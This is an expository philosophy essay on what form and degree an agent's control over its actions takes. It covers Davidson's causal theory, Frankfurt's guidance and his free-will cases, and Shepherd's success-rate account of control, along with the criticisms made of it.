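# The Shape of Agency: Forms and Degrees of an Agent's Control over Its Actions

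## What does it mean to ask what form an agent's control takes?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in the most general terms, as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. These definitions leave open what acting is, but most answers involve control. Ferrero, in *Action*, treats it as uncontroversial that an action originates in its agent, at least in the sense that some subject has privileged, direct and immediate control over it. People have no such control over a sneeze or a stumble. Philosophers dispute what form this control takes and how an agent can have more or less of it. Some look at how reliably an agent carries out its plans. Others ask whether the agent endorses the motive it acts on, or whether it would act differently if it had good reason to.

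### Doing something and having it happen

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains when one subtracts the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it. A sleeping person's arm can also go up because someone tickles them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes a common but contested reading of the question, on which a theory of action has to identify the extra ingredient that raising an arm has and the sleeper's twitch lacks.

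How a movement looks does not determine whether it is an action. Butterfill's *The Problem of Action* describes a person who trips and falls down a flight of stairs. Buster notices how much sympathy the fall earned and then expertly throws himself down the stairs. An onlooker would take both falls for accidents, but only Buster's is an action.

Everyday verbs are no better a guide to what counts as an agent, because nearly everything "does" things. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, gives the example of hogweed, a plant that can make human skin so sensitive to sunlight that it burns and scars. Hogweed does something to the skin, but it isn't an agent in the sense that interests philosophers of action, and they need to explain why.

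### The causal theory of action

On the most widely held answer, behaviour is an action when the agent's mental states cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson gave this causal theory of action its modern form in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). For Davidson, the relevant states were a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that he can get one there.

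A desire and a belief can make sense of Larry's trip without being the reason he went. Suppose that he also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. That would make just as much sense of the trip, yet Larry may have gone only for the haircut. Davidson held that only causation can mark the difference between the desire that moved Larry and the one that did not. Philosophers who reject the causal theory need another account of this difference. Some appeal to what Larry would have done in other circumstances: he would have gone even if Gus had run out of soda, and he would have stayed at home if his hair had been short. On their view, these facts reflect the goal of the trip and do not rest on causal relations between mental states and movements. This is a minority position, and the causal theory remains the standard one.

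Later causal theorists added intention as a further step. A person can want clean teeth and believe that she must go to a dentist to get them, yet not go for months. She goes only once she intends to. So in what philosophers now call the standard story of action, a desire and a belief together cause an intention, which causes the movement. Davidson himself came to accept that intentions play this role and do not reduce to desires and beliefs.

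The trouble lies in the words "in the right way", as Davidson himself saw. He described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. They cause the very movement they give him a reason to make, but he never chose to let go and didn't do so intentionally. Philosophers call this deviant causation, in which an intention or a desire causes the right result in the wrong way. The causal theorist cannot just stipulate that the result must come about in the normal way, because the normal way seems to be the way it comes about when people act, and acting is what the theory has to explain. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out the condition. Others have kept trying, and Shepherd is among those who try to do so in terms of control.

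### Guidance

Harry Frankfurt drew a different lesson from such cases in an essay also entitled "The Problem of Action" (1978). He thought that the causal theory wrongly focuses on what came before the movement, when the deciding question is "whether or not the movements as they occur are under the person's guidance" (quoted in Di Nucci, *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*). As Aguilar (2021) points out, Frankfurt identified being the agent of a movement with guiding it, so a theory that fails to explain guidance fails to explain action itself.

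Frankfurt built up the idea of guidance in two steps, beginning with purposive behaviour. Behaviour is purposive when something is ready to adjust its course against forces that would otherwise interfere, and when the explanation of the adjustment is separate from the explanation of the disturbance. If a gust of wind makes a walker sway to the left, the gust alone does not explain the corrective step to the right, which depends on something in the walker.

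Not all purposive behaviour is action, however. Carter reports that Frankfurt counted the widening of a person's pupils in fading light as purposive, but not as something the person does. A mechanism in the eye, not the person, guides the pupils. So purposive behaviour is action only if the agent guides it.

Frankfurt's best-known example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt argued that the car's movement is still under the driver's guidance, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so more or less effectively. Control in this sense is a capacity that an agent can have throughout a stretch of behaviour without ever using it. A recording of the drive would not show whether the driver had control, since a sleeping driver on a straight,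 empty road might produce the same recording. To tell the two apart, one has to know what would have happened if the driver had needed to intervene, for example because a dog ran into the road.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, thinks we must choose between guidance and causes. He recommends giving up the effort to rescue the causal theory from deviance and starting again from the intuition that control is the mark of agency. Kieran Setiya puts guidance at the centre of basic action, but describes it in terms a causal theorist can use. On his account, when someone acts intentionally, her desire causes the behaviour and continues to guide it towards its object. The climber's desire did not guide his behaviour in this way. Frankfurt's coasting driver does not decide between the two positions, since a causal theorist can say that the driver's intention to get down the hill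 keeps him ready at the wheel. The example does, however, put pressure on any theory that covers only how a movement begins.

Guidance also requires fairly little of an agent, as Frankfurt intended. He observed that spiders, too, are sometimes active and sometimes passive with respect to their bodily movements, and that the contrast is the same in people. As Butterfill lays out the argument, it follows that higher faculties that spiders lack cannot explain the contrast.

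### Free will, and why alternatives may not matter

What form an agent's control takes is a separate question from whether anyone has free will. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Compatibilists hold that people could have free will and moral responsibility even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny this.

The question of what form an agent's control takes arises whether or not determinism is true. A climber who deliberately lets go of a rope differs from one who loses their grip out of nervousness, even if the past made both events inevitable. They would still differ if determinism were false, and the mere presence of chance in a climber's brain would not explain the difference.

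Many philosophers used to treat the two questions as one because they took the relevant control to be the ability to do otherwise. Frankfurt attacked this assumption in "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969). In one version of his example, a man named Black wants Jones to kill Smith. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and he can manipulate Jones's brain to make him decide to kill Smith and do it. Black would rather not reveal himself, so he will intervene only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides for his own reasons to kill Smith, and does so without any intervention from Black. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had never existed.

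Critics reasonably ask how Black knows what Jones will decide, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out the problem as a dilemma. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, then determinism holds in the story, and an incompatibilist will not grant that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones may still be able to decide the other way. Defenders of Frankfurt have built more elaborate cases to escape the dilemma. Frankfurt himself replied in 2006 that the example had a more modest purpose, which was to show that a factor can make an action unavoidable without bringing it about. In the story, Jones's own reasons brought about the killing, even though Black's presence made it unavoidable.

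Di Nucci raises a different difficulty, which draws on Frankfurt's own philosophy. If Black had taken over Jones's brain, Jones could not have adjusted or stopped his movements. By the standard of the 1978 essay, he would not have been guiding them, and the killing would have been Black's action if it was anyone's. But then there was a way for Jones not to kill Smith, and the example fails. In another version, Black intervenes only in the decision and leaves Jones to carry out the killing himself. Di Nucci compares this Black to a passenger who grabs the wheel just long enough to make the car take an exit. Whether the killing is then Jones's own depends on whether it is enough to steer one's movements when somebody else has supplied the decision, and accounts of control disagree about this.

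So the 1969 argument has not refuted incompatibilism. Determinism might also threaten responsibility by making nobody the ultimate source of what they do, a threat the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists beside the loss of alternatives. But the argument did change what many philosophers study. To judge Jones, one naturally asks how he came to kill Smith, and Black played no part in that. So much of the work on responsibility since 1969 has studied the process that actually produced an action, and paid less attention to the options that were open.

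### Three families of account

Suppose a woman plays poker for money every night, and plays superbly. She plans a bluff and brings it off, she adapts when the table changes, and she does this again and again. If control is a matter of how well an agent carries out her plans, she has a great deal of it. Shepherd gives an account of this type, on which an agent has control over her behaviour when it repeatedly and flexibly matches her plans in circumstances that have to be carefully specified.

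A second family of accounts makes control depend on identification, the relation by which an agent stands behind a motive. These accounts go back to a 1971 article in which Frankfurt argued that persons, unlike other agents, care about which of their desires move them. He called wanting a particular desire to be the effective one a second-order volition. If the poker player loathes the craving that takes her to the table and wishes it would lose its hold on her, she does badly by this measure, however skilled she is at cards.

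A third family of accounts concerns what would make her stop. Her playing responds to reasons, whatever she feels about the craving, if she would leave the table at once on hearing that her son was in hospital and would stay at home on a night when the rent was due, but not if she would play on regardless. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give one such account. Their term "guidance control" sounds like Frankfurt's "guidance" but refers to acting from a process that is one's own and responds to reasons.

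The scores can diverge in other ways too. If the woman loved gambling without reservation and refused to leave the table for anything, even a sick child, she would identify fully with her motive but hardly respond to reasons at all. If she instead regained her good sense and peace of mind but had a tremor that made her drop her cards, only her execution would suffer.

The three families may not be rivals. Alfred Mele, a defender of the causal theory, holds that a theory of intentional action need only explain what it is to act intentionally, and that self-controlled or autonomous action is a further, more refined topic. On his view, the poker player who hates her craving clearly acts, though perhaps defectively. David Velleman thinks that an agent who disowns the motives behind her behaviour does not fully take part in it, which would make identification a condition of human action at its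 fullest.

### What a thermostat lacks

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room cools and off when it warms up, and it compensates if someone opens a window. Engineers and biologists would say that such a system has control. Shepherd explains that they mean its behaviour can be modelled in terms of goal-states and processes that drive it into them. The thermostat even seems to fit Frankfurt's description of purposive behaviour, since what explains the open window does not also explain the thermostat's adjustments. But hardly anyone would call a thermostat an agent, so agency must require more than this kind of control.

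Philosophers differ widely on what makes something an agent. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, a condition that would exclude Frankfurt's spider and the thermostat. At the other extreme, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues require no mental states. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their view, a minimal agent is a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that regulates its exchanges with them according to a goal or norm and sustains itself by its own metabolism. Bacteria meet these conditions, but a thermostat does not because nothing it does keeps it in existence.

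Shepherd requires a mental state behind the behaviour. The state must represent something as to be done, help to move the agent towards it, and belong to the agent as a whole rather than to a sub-system. The early visual system, for example, plausibly carries out controlled processing, but the person does not exercise that control. This last requirement is the main reason for excluding the thermostat. One could argue that the dial setting represents a temperature to be reached and helps to bring it about, but it is hard to identify an agent that has the setting as one of its states. As a definition of agency, the requirement would be circular, because it already refers to an agent. Shepherd concedes that it is "shifty" and relies for now on an intuitive grasp of which states belong to the agent. Later in the book he suggests, without offering a full account, that a system is an agent when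 its structure makes it appropriate to hold its behaviour to standards, often standards of rationality, and when it can meet at least some of them.

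## How can control over carrying out an action be measured?

A professional tennis player can repeatedly hit the same small patch of the court. A beginner may hit it once, and that shot is as good as the professional's. For Shepherd, the professional has more control because her shots would keep matching her plans as circumstances varied. To measure control this way, he needs to say what a plan is, when behaviour matches one, and which circumstances count.

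### Plans, and behaviour that matches them

Shepherd uses the term "plan-state" for the mental state that an agent carries out. Intentions are the clearest example, but Shepherd allows that urges, and perhaps some desires and emotions, could also count. A plan does not need the structure of a sentence. Someone might plan a walk with something like a map, or a dance step with a mental image. But a picture of the goal alone is not a plan, because it leaves out what to do. A state is also not a plan-state if the agent could never carry out any part of it, although people who always aim too high do have plans.

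Shepherd draws on Myles Brand's account of the structure of plans, which in 1986 modelled a plan as an ordered triple, <A, h, g>. A is a set of types of action. In a plan for shaving, it would include applying the cream and passing the razor over the skin. The function h orders these by how they depend on one another, so that the cream comes before the razor. g specifies which results are the goals. Brand included it because two people can do the same things in the same order and still have different plans. If one person follows a recipe to have a cake and another to test the recipe, an inedible cake is a failure only for the first.

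Because a plan has these parts, behaviour can match it in one respect and not in another. A baker who carries out each step well but in the wrong order may ruin the cake, or may still end up with a good one by luck. We can therefore ask how much control someone has over a single step, over reaching the goal, or over the plan as a whole. Plans can also be bad. Shepherd's son once planned to snatch a cherry sweet from his father's hand and eat it, but the sweet was cola-flavoured, so no amount of dexterity would have got him what he wanted.

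An action can also match its plan more or less closely. Becky, a basketball player, plans a shot that will drop through the hoop without touching anything. The ball hits the front of the rim, then the backboard, and goes in. She exercised a good deal of control, but not as much as her plan called for. She would have exercised less if the ball had fallen an inch shorter and bounced out, and less still if it had missed the rim.

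### Frankie's home run

Frankie is a hopeless baseball player. When his coach puts a ball on a stand in front of him, Frankie hits the stand more often than the ball. A film he has just seen convinced him that self-belief is all he needs, so he shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, and swings. The ball lands just beyond the fence.

Frankie's intention helped to produce exactly what he intended, so in Shepherd's terms he had perfect causal potency in those circumstances. Yet he did not exercise control in hitting the home run, even if he exercised some in swinging the bat with his eyes closed. Holding his intention fixed and changing small details shows what he lacks. The ball might arrive one mile per hour faster or an inch higher, or his muscles might be slightly more tired. In nearly all of these variations he would miss.

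Shepherd builds his definition from this test. One first chooses a plan, a level of match and a set of circumstances in which the plan-state plays a causal role in the agent's behaviour every time. The agent's degree of control is then her success rate:

degree of control = (circumstances in which the agent reaches the chosen level or better) ÷ (all circumstances in the set)

If some circumstances are more likely than others, they can be weighted by probability. The set must also be "well selected", meaning that whoever selects it roughly follows the principles for building an accurate causal model of the agent in its surroundings. They should specify what stays fixed, what varies and, where it matters, by how much. The set should also be large enough that adding more cases would hardly change the result. A set with one home run and one miss would give Frankie a useless score of 0.5.

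Shepherd illustrates the definition with Bill, who throws 100 darts, each time intending to hit the bullseye. He hits it 11 times, so his degree of control is 0.11 at the strictest level of match. He lands 46 darts within one inch of the bullseye and 82 within five inches, so his degree of control is 0.46 and 0.82 at these looser levels. A player who hit 11 bullseyes but scattered the other 89 darts over the wall would also score 0.11 at the strictest level, but would score far lower at the looser ones.

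This definition lets us compare agents only when they have the same plan, and Bill, a professional, rarely has the same plan as Torrey, who plays for fun. Bill's plan may specify his stance, finger position and where to direct his attention, while Torrey's contains little more than the target. Shepherd therefore gives a second definition, in which only the goal stays the same. An agent's control with respect to a goal, such as hitting the triple-twenty, is the rate at which she achieves it across a well-selected set of circumstances. In each case, some plan-state that includes the goal must play a causal role in what she does. Bill's larger stock of plans counts towards his control under this definition, as it should, because knowing better ways to throw is part of what makes him better at darts.

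### A profile instead of a number

Torrey may be quite good in his own pub, with his own darts, and much worse in an unfamiliar pub. Bill throws equally well almost anywhere. The following invented figures show how this affects a comparison of the two.

| | Success rate at home | Success rate elsewhere | Average, half of throws at home | Average, 90 per cent of throws at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
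| Pub player | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Professional | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The professional has more control if home and away throws count equally, and the pub player has more if nine throws in ten are at home. They have equal control when three quarters of the throws are at home. Neither player's ability changes between the last two columns.

Shepherd rejects the idea that the right set is the largest one, formed by combining all the well-selected sets, and that it would show how much control each player really has. We select a set to learn how an agent is disposed to behave under stress, say, or fatigue, and averaging over everything would obscure the factors that explain the behaviour. He compares the possession of control to a "multi-dimensional histogram", a record of how well the agent does at each level of match under each kind of condition. So we sometimes can't say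 who has more control until someone specifies the conditions. People who say "Bill has more control than Torrey" tacitly assume normal conditions, if they assume anything definite.

Recording an agent's success rates does not explain them. Shepherd says that control is whatever package of causal properties in the agent produces the profile of success rates. He thinks dispositions are the best candidates but leaves their nature open. Two critics think this explains too little. In *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency* (Frost, Paul and Shepherd 2021), a symposium exchange, Kim Frost observes that control, as Shepherd defines its possession, is a measure one reads off a causal model. A batter's shame at being jeered might be one of the causes in that model, but control is not. Carlotta Pavese makes a similar complaint about skill in *The Shape of Agency by Joshua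 Shepherd*, a review for the journal *Mind*. People who can drive a screw with a screwdriver can often manage with a coin, and psychologists explain this by people's knowledge of how tools work. A success rate measured across circumstances that include unfamiliar tools will reflect this flexibility but not explain it.

Shepherd largely accepts Frost's description, and says he tries to keep silent where he sees less clearly. That silence seems reasonable for measurement, since one can find out how far a bridge will bend under a load without a theory of steel. But it means that two agents with the same profile count as having the same control, even if they work differently inside.

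### Exercising control on a particular occasion

Agents possess control across a range of circumstances, but they exercise it on particular occasions. The natural definition, that an agent exercises control when her plan causes matching behaviour in the right way, brings back the problem of deviant causation. In Mele's example, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass, and the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks it over. The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude such cases, but it seems to mean no more than "in a controlled way".

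Shepherd tries to avoid the circularity by defining the exercise of control in terms of its possession. Suppose that Tormund succeeds at something while he is anxious but well rested. His success looks like a fluke if he usually does badly across circumstances that fix only his anxiety, but it looks normal if he usually does well across circumstances that fix only his rest. Neither set is enough to show whether the success was a fluke, because he was both anxious and rested. Shepherd therefore starts with the actual case, includes everything about Tormund and his surroundings that makes a causal difference, and models how such a situation might have varied. He calls the result a comprehensive set of circumstances.

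An agent's behaviour is then non-deviantly caused if it meets three conditions. Its degree of match to the plan must fall within the agent's normal range across the comprehensive set. The causal pathway that produced it must lead to that degree of match often enough across the set, and the plan-state must be among its causes. When all three conditions hold, the agent exercises control, and the degree of control depends on how closely the behaviour matches the plan. Frankie's home run does not qualify because it lies far outside his normal range. The philosopher's shaking hand presumably does not qualify because a hand that shakes uncontrollably could go anywhere.

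Some other causal theorists look at whether behaviour is sensitive to what the agent intends, so that a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. Scott Sehon described a pitcher who intentionally moves his arm at 70 miles per hour, even though he would have moved it at the same speed if he had intended 69 or 71. Erasmus Mayr compared a man who can wiggle his ears, but has no control over how they wiggle, with one who cannot wiggle his ears at all but once does so by a deviant route. Neither man's movements vary with the details of his intention, so sensitivity does not distinguish them. Shepherd's test does, because it holds the intention fixed and measures how often each man would succeed, and only the first could do it again.

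Wayne Wu takes a more psychological approach. Agents usually have many things they might act on and many ways to act on each, which Wu calls the many-many problem. To act, they must settle on one target and one response, though not necessarily by deliberating. Wu argues that an intention settles this by directing attention, which links the chosen target to a movement. On his view, an agent exercises control when her intention solves the problem "by directing appropriate attention-mediated coupling" (quoted in Shepherd).

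Shepherd mainly objects to the word "appropriate". If attention can link a target to a movement either deviantly or non-deviantly, Wu has not explained the difference. If every such link counts as appropriate, the word adds nothing, and Wu would have to assume that attention never goes wrong in the way intentions do. Shepherd also doubts that a mechanism found in humans sets the standard for every kind of agent. These objections do not challenge Wu's description of how people control their actions, but they show that someone who knew every mechanism involved would still need a test of whether it had worked properly. The comprehensive set is meant to provide that test.

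### Intentional action and skill

An agent can control her behaviour without achieving anything she wanted, because her plan may be a bad one. Shepherd's account of intentional action therefore requires a good plan, meaning one that is a reliable way of performing the type of action in question in the circumstances. The account also requires that a plan-state of the agent's causes her behaviour, that the behaviour matches the plan closely enough because she exercised control, and that the behaviour is close enough to the type of action to count as an instance of it. If LeBron intends to go to Los Angeles, tells his driver the right airport and boards the right plane, he goes there intentionally. He would not have gone there intentionally if he had boarded the wrong plane and strong winds had blown it to Los Angeles.

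A plan can be good in this sense without being true. Harriet, a high jumper, has a vision defect that makes the bar look higher than it is. She plans to jump harder than she needs to, and so clears the bar more reliably than she would with normal eyesight. Shepherd uses the case to argue that intentional action does not always rest on true belief, let alone knowledge.

The Shape of Agency also uses control to explain skill. A basketball player called Fish executes his moves exactly as planned, but they seldom help his team. He has control, and perhaps skill at those moves, but he is not a skilled basketball player. Skill in a whole field of activity requires high success by that field's standards, achieved through both control and an ability to make good plans. Skill at a single type of action, such as juggling, can grow in three ways. The juggler can gain control over more of the components,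 such as tossing and catching, carry out her plans successfully more often, or form better plans.

Pavese thinks that this emphasis on planning starts a regress. Planning seems to be something people do, so it should require control, and control requires a plan, which someone would have to plan in turn. The ability to make good plans also looks like a skill, so it would require a further ability to plan. She notes that Shepherd could avoid the regress by denying that planning is always an action, but she finds this unattractive. This reply seems better suited to the first regress than she suggests. Shepherd holds that people acquire some plan-states very rapidly or involuntarily, as when someone ducks to avoid a ball. If so, the chain can end with a plan that simply arises. The regress about skill is harder to stop this way, because a good chess player's plans do not just happen to be good.

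### Easy success

If control is a success rate, an agent should have a high degree of control whenever success is nearly guaranteed. Shepherd imagines an angel balanced on the head of a pin, whose intentions produce only random movements. The angel intends to fall, with no particular way in mind, and it succeeds every time because any movement will make it fall. Shepherd accepts that the falls are non-deviantly caused, whatever movement brings them about.

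Mele and Paul Moser describe a man named Mike who will win 20 dollars unless he throws two sixes. He throws a seven. Mele and Moser deny that Mike intentionally avoided the double six, because he has no control over which sides land face up. Shepherd answers with Nash, a basketball player who makes 92 per cent of his free throws. Nash could have prevented some of his misses by concentrating harder, but others happen even when he has done everything he can to improve his odds. If we can ask no more of Nash than reliability, Shepherd argues, we should ask no more of Mike. He admits that this conclusion is unintuitive. He also puts Mike's chance of winning at 92 per cent, although with two fair dice it is 35 in 36, or about 97 per cent.

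Pavese objects that Shepherd's definition can attribute control to an agent who seems to lack it. In Pavese's example, Alvin buys a ticket in his father-in-law's lottery to avoid displeasing him. He doesn't want the prize and, given the odds, is confident that he will lose. He plans to lose by buying a ticket, and in almost every variation of the circumstances he does lose. On Shepherd's definition he has nearly perfect control over losing, yet he seems to control only the purchase. Pavese agrees that control cannot require perfect reliability, but points out that this doesn't make reliability sufficient.

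She is right about the inference, but it is less clear what to add. One proposal is that agents must be able to change the odds. Shepherd rejects it because of a type of case from Joshua Gert, in which someone sets off a device that has a 92 per cent chance of killing another person. The killing is plainly intentional, although the killer cannot change that chance. Still, the killer makes it likely that someone will die who otherwise would not have, whereas Alvin's ticket gives him his only chance of winning. Comparing the action with doing nothing might therefore explain what is wrong with Alvin's case, but it would not help with Mike, who has to throw the dice to win.

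Pavese herself proposes that control requires knowledge. Nobody can know that a ticket in a fair lottery will lose, so Alvin does not control his losing. This is the right result, but it may be hard to reconcile with her reply to a different example, in which she allows that a degree of belief, and not only full belief, can amount to knowledge. A darts player who hits one bullseye in nine would need some such allowance to count as having control, since he hardly knows that his next dart will hit. But Alvin also knows that he will very probably lose, and Pavese would have to explain why this does not give him control.

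Paul applies the problem to the cases Shepherd set out to explain. Letting go of a rope and knocking over a drink are very easy. If almost any movement would succeed, then the case of the nervous climber, whose wish to be rid of his companion makes him lose his grip, seems to count as non-deviant after all. Paul suggests that the difference is why the movement occurs. The climber's thought can make him let go because it gives him a reason to, or because it frightens him.

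Shepherd replies that the traditional stories, as philosophers tell them, are not cases of easy success. Readers imagine a more controlled way of letting go, which may have been part of the plan, and the tremor looks deviant by comparison. In a true case of easy success, the plan doesn't specify how to let go, so the tremor doesn't depart from it. He adds that if a thought's power to frighten and its power to give a reason produced exactly the same behaviour in all circumstances, there would be no difference between them to capture. This last claim is hard to accept. Suppose that a climber's nerve fails every time he wants to drop someone. His success rate is perfect, but each time he loses his grip rather than letting go. Shepherd can call his claim a revision of the ordinary notion, which he says from the start he is prepared to revise, but it gives up a distinction that the causal theory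 needed to explain.

### Rare success

If an agent succeeds only 4 per cent of the time, success is abnormal for her, so it may seem that it could never be non-deviant. Shepherd responds by looking at the pathways that lead to success and failure. If the successful attempts come about differently from the others, the two groups should be measured separately. If they come about in the same way, then both successes and failures are non-deviantly caused, and luck accounts for the difference, since sometimes an agent can only put herself in a position to succeed.

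Shepherd's last high-school basketball game tests this answer. His team led by a point when an opponent, nervous and with his back to the basket, flipped the ball upwards. It spun strangely on the rim and dropped in. Shepherd denies that the opponent made the shot intentionally. Frost disagrees, because the player knew where the basket was and threw the ball towards it in order to score. The attempt was clumsy and would usually fail, but he was not relying on chance alone. Frost also describes a would-be murderer with late-stage Parkinson's disease who fires spasmodically into a dark room where he hopes his victim is. If he kills the victim, it will legally be first-degree murder, however unreliable his aim.

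Shepherd grants that a clumsy action can be intentional, and that the basketball player did some things intentionally, but says he had too little control over the shot to have made it intentionally. In the gunman's case, he denies that moral judgements should decide what counts as intentional, since someone may be fully responsible for a result he did not bring about intentionally. This position is consistent, but many people would object that the gunman did exactly what he set out to do. Shepherd also gives no figure for a "sufficient" degree of control and allows it to vary from case to case.

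### Who selects the circumstances?

An agent can also succeed by a route that looks strange. Robin, an archer, shoots at a target that he knows is around a bend. A swirling wind pushes the arrow off course, but the arrow's tail grazes a tree, which puts it back on target. Ernest Sosa denies that such a shot is intentional because the success does not manifest the archer's competence. He treats manifestation as a basic relation that we recognise by intuition and cannot define. Shepherd thinks that intuition misleads us in this case. On his view, Robin hits the target intentionally if the wind and the tree always do this, since that is how shooting works in that place, but he was lucky if the wind could easily have blown another way.

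So a great deal depends on what the set holds fixed. In an example that Pavese takes from her work with Bob Beddor, Artemis shoots at what looks like a deer but is a papier-mâché statue. The arrow goes through the statue and kills a real deer directly behind it. Pavese says that Artemis did not shoot the deer intentionally, because she did not know she was shooting one. On Shepherd's account, the answer varies with the set. Her shot is a reliable way of killing the deer if it always stands behind the statue, but not if it may wander. Shepherd says to start from the actual case and consider how it could have varied, but that does not settle how far the deer may move.

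Pavese also objects to Shepherd's wording of the definition of control, which implies that an agent has no control at all if a theorist happens to select a bad set of circumstances. This is absurd, and she repairs it by defining control relative to a well-selected set. With this change, the measure of control still depends on an observer's interests, but this does little harm. People with different interests may ask about Bill's throwing at home or away, when tired or when rested, but the answer to each question does not depend on what anyone wants it to be.

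For the exercise of control, however, we want a single verdict on whether Artemis shot the deer intentionally. Someone may insist that the set of circumstances must include ones where the deer wanders, because it was only there by luck, but that already assumes the verdict. Frost argues more generally that people who build causal models rely on a great deal of background knowledge, presumably including knowledge of which cases are deviant. Shepherd never shows that one can select a comprehensive set without this knowledge, so Frost thinks he has bypassed the problem of deviant causation without solving it.

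Shepherd replies that there is no solution of the kind Frost has in mind, which would identify a special feature that makes causation non-deviant. He says the right way to solve the problem is to understand how to move past it. He could have added that his account need not be circular, since someone could decide how far the deer may wander by studying deer, without any opinion about Artemis. But the account would still give no rule for choosing between a set that covers the next second and one that covers the whole afternoon, and these could lead to opposite verdicts.

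### Control and compulsion

Even a perfect score for control would not show that an action is voluntary. If a robber points a gun at a woman and demands her money, she may hand over her purse smoothly and exactly as she planned. Shepherd does not want to call this voluntary, so he defines voluntary control as control in which nothing prevents the agent from forming the relevant plan and nothing compels her to form it or carry it out. He does not say what compulsion is. In a footnote, he concedes that this leaves his account incomplete and relies on a rough, intuitive understanding.

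Paul argues that most of the philosophical work remains to be done at this point. The robbery victim wants to hand over her purse more than she wants to be shot, and controls her behaviour accordingly. Calling her action involuntary partly means that she has an excuse, and that ethical judgement can't be derived from a success rate. Addiction raises the same difficulty, since an addict's behaviour may flexibly and repeatedly match the plans that cause it. A man who wakes at night craving a drink may find the nearest shop shut, remember another in the next town, and come home with a bottle, night after night. Like the poker player, he would score just as highly for control if he hated the craving.

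## Does control require wanting the motive one acts on?

Two men may go out for a bottle every night with the same rate of success, though one hates his craving for drink and the other is glad of it. Frankfurt distinguished such people by what they want their own desires to be, an approach he set out in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), reprinted in Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982). He accepted that the reluctant drinker acts. The man guides his own steps to the shop, and in Frankfurt's view even a spider can guide its own movements, but the man lacks a motive that is fully his own.

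### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something. Most people have far more of these than they act on. Frankfurt used "will" for an effective desire, one that moves the agent all the way to action or would do so if the agent acted. An agent's will in this sense can differ from her intention. If she firmly intends to work all evening but the television proves too tempting, her will is the desire to watch television.

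People also have desires about their desires, called second-order desires. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. The doctor wants to have the craving, but he doesn't want to take the drug, and he may sensibly make sure that he can't get any.

A man might instead want his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that actually moves him. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition, a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. Unlike the doctor, who may have no desire for the drug at all, this man must already want to concentrate to some extent, because he could not coherently want this desire to move him if he did not have it. Frankfurt allowed that there might be odd exceptions, such as someone who admires a friend so much that he wants to act on whatever desire moves the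 friend, without knowing what it is.

According to Frankfurt, second-order volitions make someone a person. He called an agent that lacks them a wanton, and he thought that wantons include very young children, all nonhuman animals that have desires, and perhaps some adults. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it. Frankfurt admitted that this use of "person" was somewhat arbitrary, since a creature with second-order desires but no second-order volitions would already differ a good deal from other animals.

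His requirement is less demanding than it may sound, because a second-order volition is only a preference about one's motives. The preference need not be moral, and someone may form it capriciously. It need not involve a struggle either, since some people want to be kind and simply are.

### Three addicts

Frankfurt imagined three addicts whose cravings have the same physical basis and are equally irresistible, which may not be true of real addicts. The unwilling addict has two conflicting first-order desires, to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. He tries everything he can think of to resist the craving but always fails. The craving is his in the literal sense that he has it, but because he has sided against it, he can intelligibly say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug.

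The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would do what he could to revive it.

The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires as the unwilling one, and he may think hard about how to get the drug. But he has no preference about which desire should prevail, so he can neither win nor lose the struggle between them.

| | Desire that moves him | Desire he wants to move him | Is his will free? | Is he responsible for taking the drug? |
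|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | Craving | Desire to refrain | No | No |
| Willing addict | Craving | Craving | No | He may be |
| Wanton addict | Craving | No preference | No | Frankfurt did not say in 1971 |

The column on free will depends on a distinction between freedom of action, which is the freedom to do what one wants to do, and freedom of the will, which is the freedom to have the will one wants. An animal that can run in any direction it likes has freedom of action. Someone can have either freedom without the other. A woman whose door is locked without her knowledge has lost some freedom of action, but she may still decide as freely as before which of her desires to act on.

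None of the addicts has freedom of the will, because the craving would move each of them whatever he preferred. Frankfurt nevertheless held that the willing addict takes the drug "of his own free will". He explained that the craving moves the man both because he is addicted and because he wants it to, and that either reason would be enough. Frankfurt had argued in 1969 that Jones could be responsible for killing Smith even though Black would otherwise have made him do it. The willing addict's case seems similar, though not exactly, since Black never intervened, whereas the addiction is at work every time the addict takes the drug.

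Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, finds two ideas of free will here. On the first, a person's will is free only if he could have had a different will. On the second, it is enough that he has the will he wants. The willing addict meets only the second condition, and in 1971 Frankfurt reserved the term "freedom of the will" for the first. Frankfurt (2005) later changed his usage, saying in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* that a will is free when the desire that governs the action agrees with the agent's higher-order volition. By that standard, the willing addict's will seems to be free.

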